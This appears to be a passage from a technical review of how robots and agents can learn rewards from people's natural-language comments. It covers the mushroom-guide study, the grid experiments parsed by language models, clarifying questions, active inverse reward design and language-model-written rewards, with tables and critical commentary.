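The regression gives equal weight to instructions and statements of preference. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, a 2022 conference paper, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues found that which one helps a learner more depends on how long the learner will act on its own.

In their setting, a guide advises tourists who pick mushrooms. There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour's value and its texture's value. Each patch offers three different kinds, and the tourist takes one. An *instruction* names a mushroom, such as the spotted red one. A *description* gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue.

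Descriptions help in more patches than instructions do. There are 84 possible patches, and each mushroom grows in 28 of them. In the other two thirds, an instruction to pick that mushroom doesn't apply, and a tourist who takes it literally picks at random. But each colour belongs to three of the nine mushrooms, and 63 of the 84 patches contain some mushrooms of that colour and some of another. So knowing the value of green helps the tourist choose in three quarters of all patches. An instruction can also mislead where it does apply, because the spotted red mushroom was the best of the three in front of the guide, but the next patch may have a better one beside it.

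If the tourist will visit H patches before hearing from the guide again, the usefulness of a piece of advice is

(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward over all patches

With H = 1, only the present patch counts, and in simulations instructions did best. As H grew, descriptions overtook them.

The researchers then recruited people to play the guide. The 99 who passed the checks each advised 28 tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. Almost all the participants mixed the two kinds of advice. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the rest, as the model predicts.

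A listener can use this habit to work out how widely to apply a comment. The pragmatic listener in this study infers which values would have led the guide to choose these words, much as *Inverse Reward Design* infers why Alice wrote her reward. It also infers how far ahead the guide was thinking. An instruction suggests that the guide had only the present patch in mind, so the listener generalises more cautiously from it than from a description. With the participants' advice, this listener earned 0.94 per future patch, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener and 0.83 for a listener that assumed every guide was thinking only of the present patch.

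By this account, "Not over the rug with that, go round" is an instruction, and the owner was probably thinking only about this one trip, so it is weak evidence about the bedroom carpet. If she had said "Coffee stains", the case for not carrying coffee over any pale floor would be much stronger. The kind of comment is therefore evidence about how widely it applies, which the theory in the last section had to take from the prior. But the listener assumed that the values of different features were unrelated, so nothing it learned about coffee on rugs could have changed its estimate for coffee on carpets.

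In a further simulation, the listener started with the guide's advice, then went on picking mushrooms and learning from their actual rewards. Over 25 choices, it scored 9.55 points less than perfect picking would have, while a learner without advice scored 12.14 points less. Of the experiments with people's advice, this one is closest to shaping, because the task reward can still correct a wrong first guess.

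Participants chose their advice from drop-down menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The menus made the comparison clean, but they also meant that no program had to parse a sentence.

### From a comment to labelled squares

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) uses a language model to parse people's comments. The main experiment takes place on a 5-by-10 grid that represents a room. The agent makes ten moves, each either right or up, and should follow a grey path that only the person can see. Four household objects, such as a clock or a sofa, serve as landmarks. After each attempt the person types a comment, which the program processes in four steps.

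1. *Context.* It puts the comment into a prompt along with the squares that the agent visited, in order, and the name and square of each landmark, which an image detector has found. The squares have chess-style names such as b3, because older language models mixed up rows and columns when they read coordinates like (2, 3).
2. *Intent.* The language model decides what kind of comment it has: a description of the goal, an instruction, or an evaluation of the attempt. "To the left of the lamp is good" could praise a step the agent took or suggest one that it didn't.
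3. *Labels.* The model then lists the squares that the comment is about and gives each a 1 (on the path) or a 0 (off it). The program forces the answer into a fixed format, so no further parsing is necessary.
4. *Update.* The program adjusts its reward model with these labels and computes the best route under the new rewards.

For each square, the reward model keeps a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Beta(a, b) has the mean a/(a + b), where a grows with the positive labels and b with the negative ones. The update, which an earlier workshop paper, Martin-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback*, writes out with the two parameters in the opposite order, adds 1 to the matching count:

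| Labels so far | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| One positive | Beta(1.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| One negative | Beta(0.5, 1.5) | 0.25 |
| One of each | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |

The formula treats the label as certainly true. It has no term for the chance that the language model picked the wrong square or that the person miscounted the steps.

One participant approved the agent's first two steps and then told it to "go above the clock" and on through the toilet. The language model located the clock and gave the square above it, b3, a positive label, although the agent had not been there. This raised b3's mean to 0.75, while squares that nobody had mentioned stayed at 0.5. The next route goes through b3 if possible, since that adds 0.25 to the total. A reward that only scores what the agent does could not have favored b3 until the agent had wandered onto it by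 itself.

Although the agent had never visited b3, the square doesn't count as an unseen state, because the participant's comment covered it. This reward model is a table with a separate entry for each square, so it can't generalise to squares that no comment mentions.

### Results with 26 participants

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 26 people, mostly university students. Each person tried two methods of giving feedback, with four rounds per run. Some of those who wrote comments also received a short list of instructions for writing them. A run succeeded if the agent's route matched the grey path exactly after the fourth round.

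| Source of the reward | Runs | Perfect paths |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, with writing instructions | 51 | 25.5% |
| Comments, no instructions | 45 | 0% |
| Choosing the better of two routes | 56 | 0% |
| Tone of the comment only | 41 | 0% |
| True reward for each square (simulated) | 50 | 25.0% |
| True total for the route (simulated) | 50 | 0% |

(A quarter of 50 runs is 12.5, so one of those two figures must be slightly off.) An agent moving at random would match the path about once in a thousand attempts, so 25.5% after four comments is a good result. After one comment, the instructed group had cut wrong steps by 42%, more than the true reward for each square did. The true reward was ahead by the fourth round, but the difference was not statistically significant.

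The instructions told people to refer to steps by number or to squares by the nearest furniture, and to avoid things the language model couldn't interpret. With these instructions, 70.6% of the labels were correct, compared with 63.7% of the labels derived from choosing between two routes. The instructions raised label accuracy by 19.1%. If that means percentage points, as it does in the paper's comparison with route choices, only about half of the labels from uninstructed comments were correct. The average comment was about 17 words long in both groups, so instructed participants did not write more. Without instructions, comments did no better than choosing between routes (p = 0.55). Free language may contain more information than a choice between two routes, but in this experiment the agent benefited only when people had been told what the language model could interpret.

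The comparison with the tone-only baseline is less fair than it looks. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues credit this baseline to Sumers and colleagues, but it gives every square on the route the same score, and participants were asked only for comments such as "it is horrible" or "amazing". The 2020 method from Sumers and colleagues also used the target of each comment, and it worked best with descriptions, which the baseline leaves out.

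The study is also smaller than it looks from the number of runs. There were 193 runs with human feedback, or about seven per person, so the 51 instructed runs probably came from around a dozen people. Even if all 51 were independent, an observed success rate of 25.5% would be compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 39%.

The researchers also gave the same comments to other language models. With instructed comments, the success rate was 9.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 25.5% for GPT-4o (the model in the main experiment), 27.5% for o1 and 31.4% for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning. Sonar Reasoning succeeded in only three more runs than GPT-4o, but its routes also had 30% fewer wrong steps. These replays may understate what a better model can do, because the participants had written their later comments in response to GPT-4o's routes. With uninstructed comments, no model got above 8.8%. Current models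 are much stronger and would probably make better use of clear comments, but they still couldn't follow a grey path that isn't in the prompt.

### Ten comments for an arm and a cube

In a larger world the program can't keep a separate entry for each state, so Martín-Urcelay and colleagues replaced the table with a small neural network, which predicts a reward for any state from the labelled ones. They tried it on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that should hold its fingertip near a target. The person watches a video and types comments such as "Go to the left of the blue circle", and the language model labels positions of the arm as good or bad. After ten comments, the network gave a high reward only to a small area around the target, and the agent's reward had risen by 40%. When the feedback was instead ten choices between pairs of videos, the network still gave high rewards to large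 areas, and the agent kept repeating a movement with the arm fully bent. Training on the true reward worked better than either kind of feedback.

Here the reward does extend to states that nobody commented on, but the reward network's input made this easier. The researchers hid the target from the language model to show that it could work from the comments alone. Before training the reward network, they restored the complete description of each state, which includes the distance to the target. The network then only had to learn that small distances are good to score every position of the arm. The network that learned from pairs of videos had the same input, so the comparison between the two is still fair. The result doesn't show how well ten comments would generalise without an input like this distance.

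The other test used a Rubik's Cube. The agent had ten moves to produce an orange X on the front face, and it learned to do so after ten comments. An agent given the true reward, which gave 2 points for each correct orange square, got stuck with three of the five squares in place. Such a partial reward can trap an agent that must disturb some correct squares to place the rest. A person can change the advice as the agent changes, for example by asking for the corners that are still missing.

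The comments were unusually good, though. One of the researchers wrote them for both the arm and the cube, and the first comment about the cube stated that the goal was an orange X on both diagonals. Choosing between two videos can't convey that, so the comparison partly reflects the advantage of being told the goal instead of having to guess it. In a second cube task, an Italian flag, the agent reached a reward of 6.67 out of a possible 7.88 after five comments and then stopped improving. The researchers suspect that the result looked good enough to the evaluator, who then had nothing left to criticise.

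### How comments go wrong

The uninstructed comments from the grid failed in three ways that the researchers identify, and each calls for a different repair.

Some comments contained *references that the model could not resolve*. "Follow the gray path until you reach the star" is clear to anyone looking at the screen, but neither the path nor the star was in the prompt. The researchers could not have added them, because the agent was supposed to learn where they were. The owner of the flat would create the same problem if she told the robot to avoid "the bit where Grandma fell".

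Others *compared the route with earlier attempts*. One participant wrote that the latest route was "not even as good as the initial one" and told the agent to go back to its first attempt, but the prompt contained only the current route. This is the easiest fault to fix, because the program could include the earlier routes in the prompt.

The last group described movements, as in "go up more on the right". The reward model scores squares rather than movements, but Martín-Urcelay and colleagues point out that a program could label actions instead of squares.

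*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning from comments that compare movements, such as "move farther from the stove". The researchers first trained a network on pairs of robot movements, each with a sentence about how the two differ, until adding the numbers for a sentence to the numbers for a movement gave roughly the numbers for the improved movement. When a user then comments on a movement, the program trains the reward to score the predicted improvement above both the movement the user saw and the improvements that other comments would have produced. The second comparison assumes that the user picked the comment that mattered most. In a study with a real robot, users rated the results 23.9% higher than those from choosing between pairs of movements, and the method took 11.3% less time.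 However, it requires an initial collection of movements and sentences, which the language model in the grid experiment did not need.

Fixing the format would still leave wrong labels. Even when participants received instructions, 29.4% of the labels were wrong, and the language model did not cause all of these errors. "The first half of the trajectory is bad" can be a fair summary of five steps of which two were fine, but a literal parser will label all five as bad. People also differ in what they mention. When two instructed participants watched the agent in the same rooms, on average only 22% of their combined set of labels was common to both. For uninstructed participants, the average was 10%.

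The grid could hardly produce a mistake of scope, where the program understands a comment but applies it to too many situations, because a comment like "Above the clock" refers to one square or perhaps a few. The risk is greater with a comment like "Not over the rug with that", which could cover half the flat. Language models trained on written feedback also make this mistake.

### Would a vote among models help?

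Martín-Urcelay and colleagues propose giving each comment to several language models and keeping only the labels that most of them produce. In a first check with five models, labels were correct 84% of the time when all five produced them and 43% of the time when only one did. The Beta update treats both kinds of label the same, and a positive label moves a square's estimate from 0.5 to 0.75. But if the square was equally likely to be good or bad, a positive label with a 43% chance of being right should lower the estimate slightly.

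So agreement among the models is informative, and a vote would remove many bad labels. It would also leave far fewer labels overall, since at least three of the five models agreed on only 73.3% of the labels from instructed comments and 48.5% of those from other comments. The researchers leave the vote for future work, so it isn't known whether an agent would learn faster from fewer, cleaner labels.

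A vote works best when the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, so replacing weaker voters with stronger ones would not make the votes more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

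Those questions offered a few tempting wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that when wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, the right answer can win even if fewer than half of the voters find it. The grid is closer to this case, because a model that has to guess where the grey path runs can choose among 50 squares, and five models will often guess differently. The vote then discards the guesses, which is better than training on them, but the agent learns nothing from the comment.

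A vote among models would help least in deciding which situations a comment covers. If five models trained on similar text were asked whether the owner's remark applies to a dry towel, they would probably all assume that she is worried about stains and answer no. If they were wrong, their agreement would make a shared guess look like a reliable label.

### What the landmarks supply

In the grid, the reward depends only on position, and the landmarks let people name positions that the language model can look up. Position isn't enough for the rug, because the three readings of the owner's remark differ over what the robot carries and what other floors are like. A program that parsed every grid comment perfectly could still fail to tell the three readings apart.

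The participants could also see the correct path, drawn on the screen in grey. They could still be vague or miscount, but they were unlikely to be unsure what they wanted or to discover a new preference halfway through, such as minding the towel as well. People at home have no such line to follow. Each run also started from the same blank reward model, so nothing a person taught the agent in one room carried over to the next. The study therefore measures how quickly an agent can learn one path from someone who knows it, and leaves open how useful a comment is in another room or for another task. The researchers also had to write a new prompt by hand for each new kind of environment.

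Communication went only one way, so if "above the clock" could mean either the next square up or any square higher up, the language model had to pick one. The participant could discover a mistake only by watching the next route, and correcting it used up one of the four comments.

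## Experiments with agents that ask clarifying questions

An agent that can ask what a comment meant has to decide whether an answer is worth the interruption, and which question to ask.

### What a question is worth

The owner's "Not over the rug with that" could still mean three things: never cross this rug (A), never cross it with a drink (B), or never carry a drink over anything that stains (C). Suppose the robot assigns these readings probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It is about to make two trips she hasn't commented on, carrying a dry towel over the rug and coffee over the bedroom carpet. The penalty is 1 for a detour and 10 for a crossing she would have forbidden.

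If the robot can't ask, it should take both detours. Each detour has a penalty of 1, while the expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for crossing the rug with the towel and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for crossing the carpet with coffee.

Now suppose the robot asks, "May I carry towels over the rug?" The answer is yes under B and C, so it avoids the towel detour with probability 0.8. If it instead asks, "Does the bedroom carpet count too?", the answer is no with probability 0.5, and the robot then avoids the carpet detour. Either question can also help on the other trip. If the carpet counts, C is right and the towels may cross the rug. If towels are forbidden, A is right and the coffee may cross the carpet.

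| Question | Information | Saved on the towel trip | Saved on the carpet trip | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the carpet count? | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| May I carry towels over the rug? | 0.72 bits | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The information column gives the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the readings. A yes-or-no question yields at most 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. The carpet question is therefore more informative, but it saves less on the trip it asks about (0.5 compared with 0.8) and no more in total.

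The totals are no longer tied if the owner is sometimes careless and gets, say, one answer in ten wrong. The carpet question still yields more information, 0.53 bits against 0.36, but it now saves only 0.3, while the towel question saves 0.54. When she replies that the carpet doesn't count, there is still a 10% chance that it does, so risking a loss of 10 is no better than taking the detour. The most informative question therefore isn't always the most valuable, because a change in belief has value only if it would alter the robot's route.

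If the penalty for interrupting the owner is more than 1, the robot should ask neither question and take the detours. If the answers are reliable, asking both questions saves 1.3, so the second adds only 0.3 and may not be worth asking even if the first was. But the robot can reuse an answer, so one question saves about 30 if the robot makes both trips every day for a month.

### Asking about the reward itself

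*Inverse Reward Design* treats the reward a designer writes as evidence only about the behaviour she found best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this limit with an agent that buys flights. Alice likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the right flight, a nonstop one for $7. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because the omission never led the agent to pick one wrongly. Given a new list of flights, the agent wrongly picks an overnight one.

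The remedy is for the program to ask Alice to choose between two rewards, both of which ignore stops. Under one, the agent would buy a $6 overnight flight, and under the other, an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she minds flying overnight. The program updates its beliefs with the formula from inverse reward design and then picks the next question.

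It picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over possible true rewards of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, the unit used above. The first term is high when the program can't predict which option Alice will choose. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even given her true reward. Without this second term, the program would favour pairs of options that she finds equally good, where her choice is nearly random and the program learns nothing from it.

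The researchers tested this on the flight task, with 100 flights described by 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. They measured *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the program's estimate of the reward instead of the true reward, in 100 new environments. Even small questions chosen at random outperformed ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and choosing them by information gain worked substantially better. A second type of question, in which Alice sets the weight of one feature while the program fixes the others, also worked well.

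All the answers came from a formula that simulated a designer who makes occasional mistakes. The program interpreted them with the same formula and error rate, so it had a correct model of its user, which it wouldn't have with a real designer. In a further test, the program treated each feature as counting separately, although the true reward depended on combinations of features. The answers left it with little uncertainty, but its regret stayed high.

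### Choosing the form of the question

A person can approve an action, correct it, rank two actions or demonstrate a better one, and these take different amounts of effort. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the robot choose which form of feedback to request as well as which state to ask about. The robot already has a correct task reward and learns a separate penalty for side effects such as breaking a vase. It plans with the sum of the two, so the penalty changes the robot's objective instead of only guiding learning, as a shaping reward would.

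In each round, the program groups states with similar features and draws more of its questions from groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks the feedback format f with the highest score:

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will respond in that format, and C(f) is the effort it takes. In the square root, t is the round number, n_f is the number of responses in that format so far, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This term favours formats that the program has rarely received. Anand and Saisubramanian call V_f information gain, but they compute it as the gap between the feedback and the predictions of the model trained on it. Dividing by V_f therefore favours formats whose feedback the model has learned to predict.

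This is closer to the coffee calculation than information gain alone is, because it includes the person's effort, but it still leaves out how bad a mistake would be. The program also needs ψ and C in advance, either from an expert or from earlier interactions with the user.

Across four simulated tasks, the adaptive method's side effects did about as much damage as those of the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included always using the lowest-cost question format and always using the one most likely to get a reply. In a city navigation task where some damage was unavoidable, the average travel cost was 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects, 49.2 with the learned penalties and 51.4 with the true ones. The learned penalties thus led the robot to accept most of the extra travel that the true ones did.

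The researchers simulated the feedback, except for recorded human play and eye movements in an Atari game, and assumed that it was immediate and accurate. Extending the labels to unseen states was also easy, because the classifier that labelled the rest of the city had only two inputs, the type of surface and whether there was a puddle. These inputs had three possible combinations (concrete, grass, and grass with a puddle), and the program drew at least one question from each of three groups in every round. An unseen state was therefore usually a patch of grass like those the program had already asked about.

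### Twelve people and a robot arm

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) tested a query about rewards with real users. The robot learns from demonstrations to carry a coffee cup. If a person guides the arm past a laptop at widely varying distances, the demonstrations alone can't show whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

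The program looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been attending to them. It judges this by comparing the variation with that in simulated movements that either do or don't take each feature into account. Before the robot asks for help, a language model removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names a feature in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations. It learns how to handle that feature from the new demonstrations and everything else from the old ones.

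In simulation, this worked better than asking about random features. In the user study, 12 participants guided a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without explanation, first showed the movement it currently rated best, or named the feature it was unsure about. In each condition, every participant gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The study measured how much the true reward of the movements the robot would choose changed, on a scale where 1 is the difference in reward between the worst and best test movements.

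| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| gave no explanation | −0.018 |
| showed its current movement | −0.016 |
| named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The difference is statistically significant but small, about 4% of the range, and it comes largely from the special weighting the program gave to demonstrations that followed an explanation. When Merker and colleagues removed this weighting, those demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, much like the others. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, although the trend still favoured explanations.

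The explanation changed what people did. Most said they had concentrated on the named feature, and their movements varied more on the other features. So asking may help mainly by establishing what the reply is about. That would be useful for spoken comments too, since "yes, that's fine" is easy to interpret when it follows a question about towels.

Participants didn't find that the explanations took less work. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the movement and two preferred neither. One participant who liked seeing the movement found it easier to adjust an existing path than to start from an abstract description of the problem.

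The study leaves out two difficulties of asking questions. The robot always named the right feature, because the researchers had decided in advance which one was missing. They also told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody could reply that the laptop was unimportant. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters and only then request demonstrations. For the rug, asking whether it matters might be enough.

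### Training a model to ask

In the experiments described so far, agents ask people about rewards. Researchers have also used rewards to train a model to ask questions about a request. The model uses the reply to complete that request, but not to build a reward for later situations.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a small vision-language model to fetch objects in simulated homes. For example, a user asked for "the cup" when there were several, and the agent had to search the home, ask yes-or-no questions and bring the right one. It could ask only about an object's appearance, location or size. Another language model, given the identity of the requested cup, answered the questions.

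Its reward at each step was

r = r₁·success + r₂·subgoal + r₃·useful question − r₄·question over budget − r₅

Each word equals 1 if the event happened on that step and 0 otherwise, and r₅ is a small penalty for every step. Before training, a language model with a complete description of the home wrote the subgoals and the best sequences of questions. If all four cups are on the same table, the agent gets no reward for asking "Is it on the table?" but does get one for asking "Is it the red cup?" The rewards for useful questions total at most 1 per attempt.

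The middle terms are shaping rewards, and here they made the difference between learning and not learning:

| Training | Success in new homes | Success on harder requests in new homes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards for success and subgoals | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Full reward, including useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| Imitation of example runs, no rewards | 48.2% | 34.1% |

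The harder requests required more questions than any in training, for example because the agent had to tell three or four objects apart instead of two. The fully trained agent asked roughly 2.5 times as many questions as necessary. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained versions with different question budgets and found that success rose with the budget. The best trade-off between success and number of questions depends on how much the user minds being asked.

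In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to ask questions while booking hotels, trains and restaurants. The reward had two parts, one for using the required format and one for the quality of the question, which another language model judged by criteria such as relevance and specificity. The model got no reward for completing the booking, but the success rate still rose from 25.6% with prompting alone to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A language model with a hidden list of goals played the customer.

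The evidence that reinforcement learning was necessary is weak. A simpler method, which trained the model directly on pairs of successful and failed conversations, reached 45.7%, and the difference between this and the reinforcement learning result is well within the margins of error. The researchers also evaluated the model on the same set of dialogues they had used to generate the training data. The reward never penalised unnecessary questions, and the model earned full marks for format only if its output contained a question. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that this could encourage long or repetitive questions.

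### A reward for both decisions

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method with one reward for what to ask and another for whether to ask. The main test uses questions about financial tables. For example, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" is ambiguous if the table covers both 2018 and 2019. A model that asks which period the user means gets the year and answers correctly, while one that asks for "more context" gets the same question back and then gives a wrong total.

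The reward at step t is

r_t = F·[last step] + α·IG_t·[question asked at t] + b·[last step]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. F, between 0 and 1, measures how well the final answer matches the correct one, and α is 0.3. IG_t, the information gain, measures how much the user's reply helps:

IG_t = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

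A fixed copy of a language model supplies both probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, IG_t is log 3, or about 1.1, and the question gets a reward of 0.33. If the reply only repeats the request, the reward is close to zero. The program limits IG_t to between −0.5 and 2 so that one lucky question can't dominate training.

The last term, b, depends on whether the request was really ambiguous. The model gets +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, −0.3 for not asking about one, −0.3 for asking about a clear request and 0 for answering a clear request directly. Li and colleagues removed each part in turn:

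| Version | Answer score (F) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without b | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without IG | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |

So b mostly taught the model to ask, and IG made the questions more useful. Using a fixed copy of the model to supply the probabilities also helped. When the model in training supplied them, the score fell to 0.607, probably because the reward kept shifting as the model changed. Each result comes from a single training run.

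The 26% in the first row is a bigger problem than it looks because only 16% of the requests in this data set are ambiguous. If the test requests have the same mix, about six in ten of the conversations in which the model asks a question began with a clear request. The simulated user is GPT-4o with the true intent in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't capture how tired a person might get of answering.

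The reward for asking about an ambiguous request is also fixed at 0.3, whether a wrong guess would ruin a rug or waste a minute. The formula for b also requires someone to label each training request as ambiguous or clear. The owner's remark would be difficult to label, since it seemed clear until the towel came up.

### Resolving ambiguity without asking

A robot can sometimes avoid asking a question by combining an instruction with a demonstration it already has. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) gives a language model both. IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The instruction "Stay away" leaves out the object to avoid, but if the person guides the arm in a curve around a laptop, they probably mean the laptop. To make the detour easier to spot, the program also shows the model the shortest path between the demonstration's start and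 end points and prompts it for an instruction that would explain the difference. If several instructions fit, the model returns them all, and each becomes a training example.

The language model then writes a *mask*, a list that marks each number in the description of the state as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to the instruction. During training, the program randomly changes one irrelevant number at a time and penalises the reward model if its output changes:

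penalty = Σ (1 − m_j) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

Here m_j is the mask for number j, and the sum runs over all the numbers in all the states of the demonstrations. The penalty discourages the reward model from learning accidental patterns, for example that the table was on the left in every demonstration. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but a mistake in the mask would then remove useful information completely. With a penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistaken mask.

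In tests with a simulated and a real robot arm handing over a mug, Hwang and colleagues report results up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. The simulated preferences combined five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug, and the user could want more of each, want less of it or not care. That gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where the user cares about none of the features. A single reward model takes the instruction as an input, so it can produce a reward for a preference it wasn't trained on. But each new preference comes with its own instruction, which the robot with the towel doesn't get.

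The demonstration is more useful for identifying a missing object than for determining scope. If the owner carries her coffee around the rug, comparing her path with the shortest one suggests that she is avoiding the rug, but all three readings predict that detour. The choice between them then depends on the mask. If it marks what the robot is carrying as irrelevant, the reward treats towels like coffee, as in reading A. If it marks the object as relevant, the reward can differ between the two, although the demonstration still doesn't show how to treat a towel. The language model's guess about relevance thus affects every unseen state, and the owner is never told about it. Asking her would interrupt her but would reveal the guess.

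### Knowing that a state is new enough to ask about

When the owner tells the robot to fetch a towel, her request is clear, but something she said last week about coffee is ambiguous. The fetching agent, the booking agent and CIGAsk all look for ambiguity in the current request and conversation, so their results don't show that a model would detect it in an earlier remark.

The methods that query rewards track their uncertainty, but they can also miss new features. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. If there is no lava in training, Alice's answers don't depend on what she thinks of it, so a question about lava has an expected information gain of zero and the program will never choose it.

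The variation test used by Merker and colleagues has a similar weakness. It flags features that vary a lot across demonstrations, so it doesn't flag a feature that stays constant. If the robot held a cup of coffee in every demonstration, the person would probably appear to have carefully controlled what it carried.

A question in words can avoid the lava problem, because the owner can say whether the bedroom carpet counts while the robot is still in the kitchen. The robot could keep the three readings, check each planned trip against them, and consider asking whenever they disagree. They disagree about the towel, so the robot would then use the calculation at the start of this section to decide whether to ask her. Somebody or something has to think of the right readings, and a language model is a natural candidate. In the study of the robot arm, though, the language model only shortened a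 list of features that the researchers had written.

The other weak point is the reliability of the answers. Simulated users knew exactly which cup, booking or year they wanted, and Li and colleagues say they have not tested how well their method handles noisy or human replies. The owner may never have thought about the bedroom carpet until the robot asks, and may say "better not" because that is the safe reply. In the example above, a 10% error rate removed the carpet question's entire benefit on the carpet trip. Before relying on such questions, a designer would need to know how often people's answers match what they later turn out to want.

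## Simulation experiments: rewards written or scored by a language model

A clarifying question settles a few cases at most, and the program still needs a reward for every step the robot takes, including its first step onto the bedroom carpet. Researchers have tried three ways of getting that reward from a language model, mostly in simulation, where a robot can fail thousands of times without breaking anything.

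The language model can write the reward as *code* before training starts, and the same formula then computes the reward in every state. With *direct scoring*, the training program sends the language model a description of what the robot has just done and receives a score, repeating this every few steps. For a *distilled* reward model, the language model labels a sample of states, and a small network trained on those labels predicts the reward in all other states.

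The formula, the language model and the network all give some number for the carpet. The formula can account for the carpet only if one of its variables reflects it. The language model can score the carpet afresh if the description mentions it. The network interpolates between labelled states, so its score depends on which of them the carpet resembles.

In most of the experiments below, the language model produces a reward for one task, and the researchers train and test the agent on that same task. Faster learning doesn't show that any of these rewards is correct in a new state.

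### Counting actions in an Atari game

Before anyone used large language models for this, *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) described a network called LEARN, trained on labels from people to tell whether an instruction matched a stretch of play. The researchers cut recordings of people playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge into 2,708 three-second clips, and online workers wrote instructions for the clips, like "Jump over the skull while going to the left". The researchers created mismatched examples by pairing play with an instruction for another clip, or an instruction with random actions.

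LEARN never sees the screen. Its input is the instruction and the share of time that the player spent on each action, say 40% moving left and 10% jumping. If p_R is the probability it gives to a match and p_U the probability it gives to a mismatch, the potential is

φ = p_R − p_U

and the shaping reward is the discounted change in φ from one step to the next. With the skull instruction, the agent gains reward as jumps and leftward moves come to fill more of its play.

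The test had 15 tasks, each with a fixed start, a fixed goal and a task reward of 1 for reaching it. Workers wrote three instructions per task. The researchers trained 10 agents for each instruction and compared them with 10 agents that had only the task reward. After 500,000 steps, the agents with instructions had succeeded 1,529 times on average and the others 903 times. The first figure is 69% higher, though the paper reports 60%. The instructions made learning significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one.

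Goyal and colleagues kept 10 of the level's 24 rooms out of LEARN's training data, for validation and testing. These rooms held familiar objects in new layouts. Few of the later studies separate their data like this. The new rooms posed little difficulty here, though, because a network that sees only actions can't distinguish one room from another. The researchers suggest that actions were enough because a player can use most objects in the game in only one way. Such a network wouldn't help the coffee robot, which makes the same movements on a rug as on kitchen tiles.

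### Text2Reward and Eureka

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Reward*, had GPT-4 write the reward as a Python program. Their system works as follows.

1. A person states the goal in a sentence, such as "push the chair to the marked position".
2. An expert summarises the simulator as a set of Python classes. These list what the code can read, for example the position of each gripper finger and the points on the chair's surface.
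3. GPT-4 writes a reward function, with a list of useful mathematical functions to draw on. In one version, the prompt also includes a stored reward function for the most similar instruction.
4. The program runs the code and passes any error messages back to GPT-4. This step cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.
5. An agent trains on the reward.
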